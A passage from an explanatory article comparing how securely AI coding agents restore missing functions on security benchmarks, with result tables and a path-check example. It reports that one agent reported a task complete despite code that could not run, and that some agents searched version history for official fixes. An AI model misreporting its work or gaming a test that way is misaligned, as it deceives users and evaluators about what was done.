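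The agents did best on memory errors, where 44% of the working programs were secure. The share was 28% for injection and 20% for access control. It was 3% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something it shouldn't, and 1% for exposing private information.

Wu and colleagues explain this by what each defence requires. A careful programmer checks that a list isn't empty before reading from it, whether or not an attacker is involved. But which files a server may read for a stranger depends on how people will use the application, which the code doesn't show.

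Their example is LocalAI, a program for running language models. One of the missing functions loads a file from an address that the user supplies, which can point to the server's own disk. In Python, the repaired version would look something like this:

```python
def read_model_file(address):
    path = Path(address.removeprefix("file://")).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(MODELS_DIR):
        raise PermissionError("outside the models folder")
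    return path.read_text()
```

All six agents left out the check in the middle. In GPT-5.6 Sol's version, for example, a user could read the server's list of accounts and the running program's settings, which may include passwords. A human developer unsure of the rule could have asked someone, but the agents could not ask questions during the test.

#### Agents that tested only ordinary input

Agents can write their own tests, but this helps security only if the tests include attacks. In one task, the agent had to restore a service that imports settings from a ZIP archive of YAML files. Kimi K3 wrote a test program, noticed that a damaged archive would be reported as a successful import, and fixed the problem. Its final version passed all 33 of its own checks and all 14 hidden functional tests. But it used a YAML loader that lets a file create almost any object on the server, and all four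 attacks succeeded. None of the agent's 33 checks included a malicious file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe loader and passed all the functional and security tests.

The extra freedom also gives an agent more ways to fail. On the same task, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't compile the project in the usual way without internet access. It attributed the failure to the network, reread its code instead, and reported the work complete, even though the code called a method that doesn't exist. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 had the same problem but found the necessary files on the machine.

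Security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model to find out why they failed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. Memorised code therefore sometimes lowered a model's score, although researchers usually worry that it will inflate scores.

### Whether a reminder or more effort helps

Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents with one added sentence, which asked for code that was functional, secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

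| Model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

The first three models gained far more from the reminder than the one to four points that three older closed models gained from a similar sentence on CWEval, and they produced almost as much working code as they did without it. These agents were evidently capable of writing more secure code than they had by default. The reminder also widened GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GLM-5.3 from 3 points to 8, so a comparison without it understates how much the two differ when a user asks for secure code. Claude Fable 5 was not among the four models.

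Even with the security reminder, nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs could be attacked. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack knowledge of secure coding. That may be true of some weaknesses, but scores for request forgery and exposed information stayed among the lowest, and a general request for security doesn't tell an agent which files or data are off limits. Users who know these limits would do better to state them.

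Results for models working without an agent are mixed. On *BaxBench*, 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs were working and secure when it was given a general security reminder, compared with 60% in the main test. In *RealSec-bench*, five general security rules helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, but cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of working functions from 16.2% to 9.5%.

None of these benchmarks compares the same agent at different levels of reasoning effort. Wu and colleagues used the highest setting for every model, so too little effort can't explain the models' low scores. A lower setting might have produced even lower scores.

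The number of steps an agent takes is only indirect evidence. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps and secured the most tasks, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 took about twice as many steps. For most models, the secure solutions took no more steps than the vulnerable ones. The agents seem to have made the decisive choice, such as which YAML loader to use, while writing the code and not revisited it.

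### How much of an agent's score belongs to the model

The software around a model supplies its instructions and tools, and decides what it sees after each step. In *SoK*'s tests on CWEval, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote about half again as many working and secure programs when it worked as an agent. Von Arx and colleagues tried something similar on *BaxBench*, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These are the results on the original tests:

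| Model | Set-up | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single prompt | 80% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent | 81% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | Single prompt | 57% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | Agent | 74% | 59% |

Sonnet led GPT-5 by 18 points with a single prompt, but GPT-5 led by 5 points when the models ran as agents. GPT-5 gained because more of its programs worked, even though the share of working programs that were secure fell from 91% to 80%.

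The instructions also differed, so some of Sonnet's loss may come from their wording. The single prompt asked for good security practice, while the agents were told to write their own tests for correctness and security. With the newer exploits, Sonnet fell only from 54% to 49%, but the order of the two models still reversed.

The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the software security vendor Endor Labs, tests the same model in different coding tools. GPT-5.5 has a functional score of 84.9% in the code editor Cursor but only 62.6% in Codex. Its security scores are much closer, at 24.0% in Cursor and 22.4% in Codex. A reader who saw only the Codex result could underestimate GPT-5.5's programming ability.

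The model matters too. In an earlier version of the leaderboard, in Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?*, Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor scored 84.4% for function, nearly the same as GPT-5.5's later score there, but only 7.8% for security. The software may have changed between the two tests, but probably not enough to account for a threefold difference in security scores.

An agent's score also depends on what it can look up. Endor Labs found that some agents had searched a project's version history for the official fix, and added a check to detect this. Wu and colleagues deleted the history beforehand.

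Their comparison still doesn't separate the effect of each model from that of the product it ran in. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and the other five in Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's safety filter also rejected some of Claude Fable 5's attempts, so its score partly reflects the filter and might be higher without it. The Chinese models ran in a competitor's software and might perform better in other software. Running every model in several agents would separate these effects, but six models, three agents and 450 tasks would require 8,100 runs.
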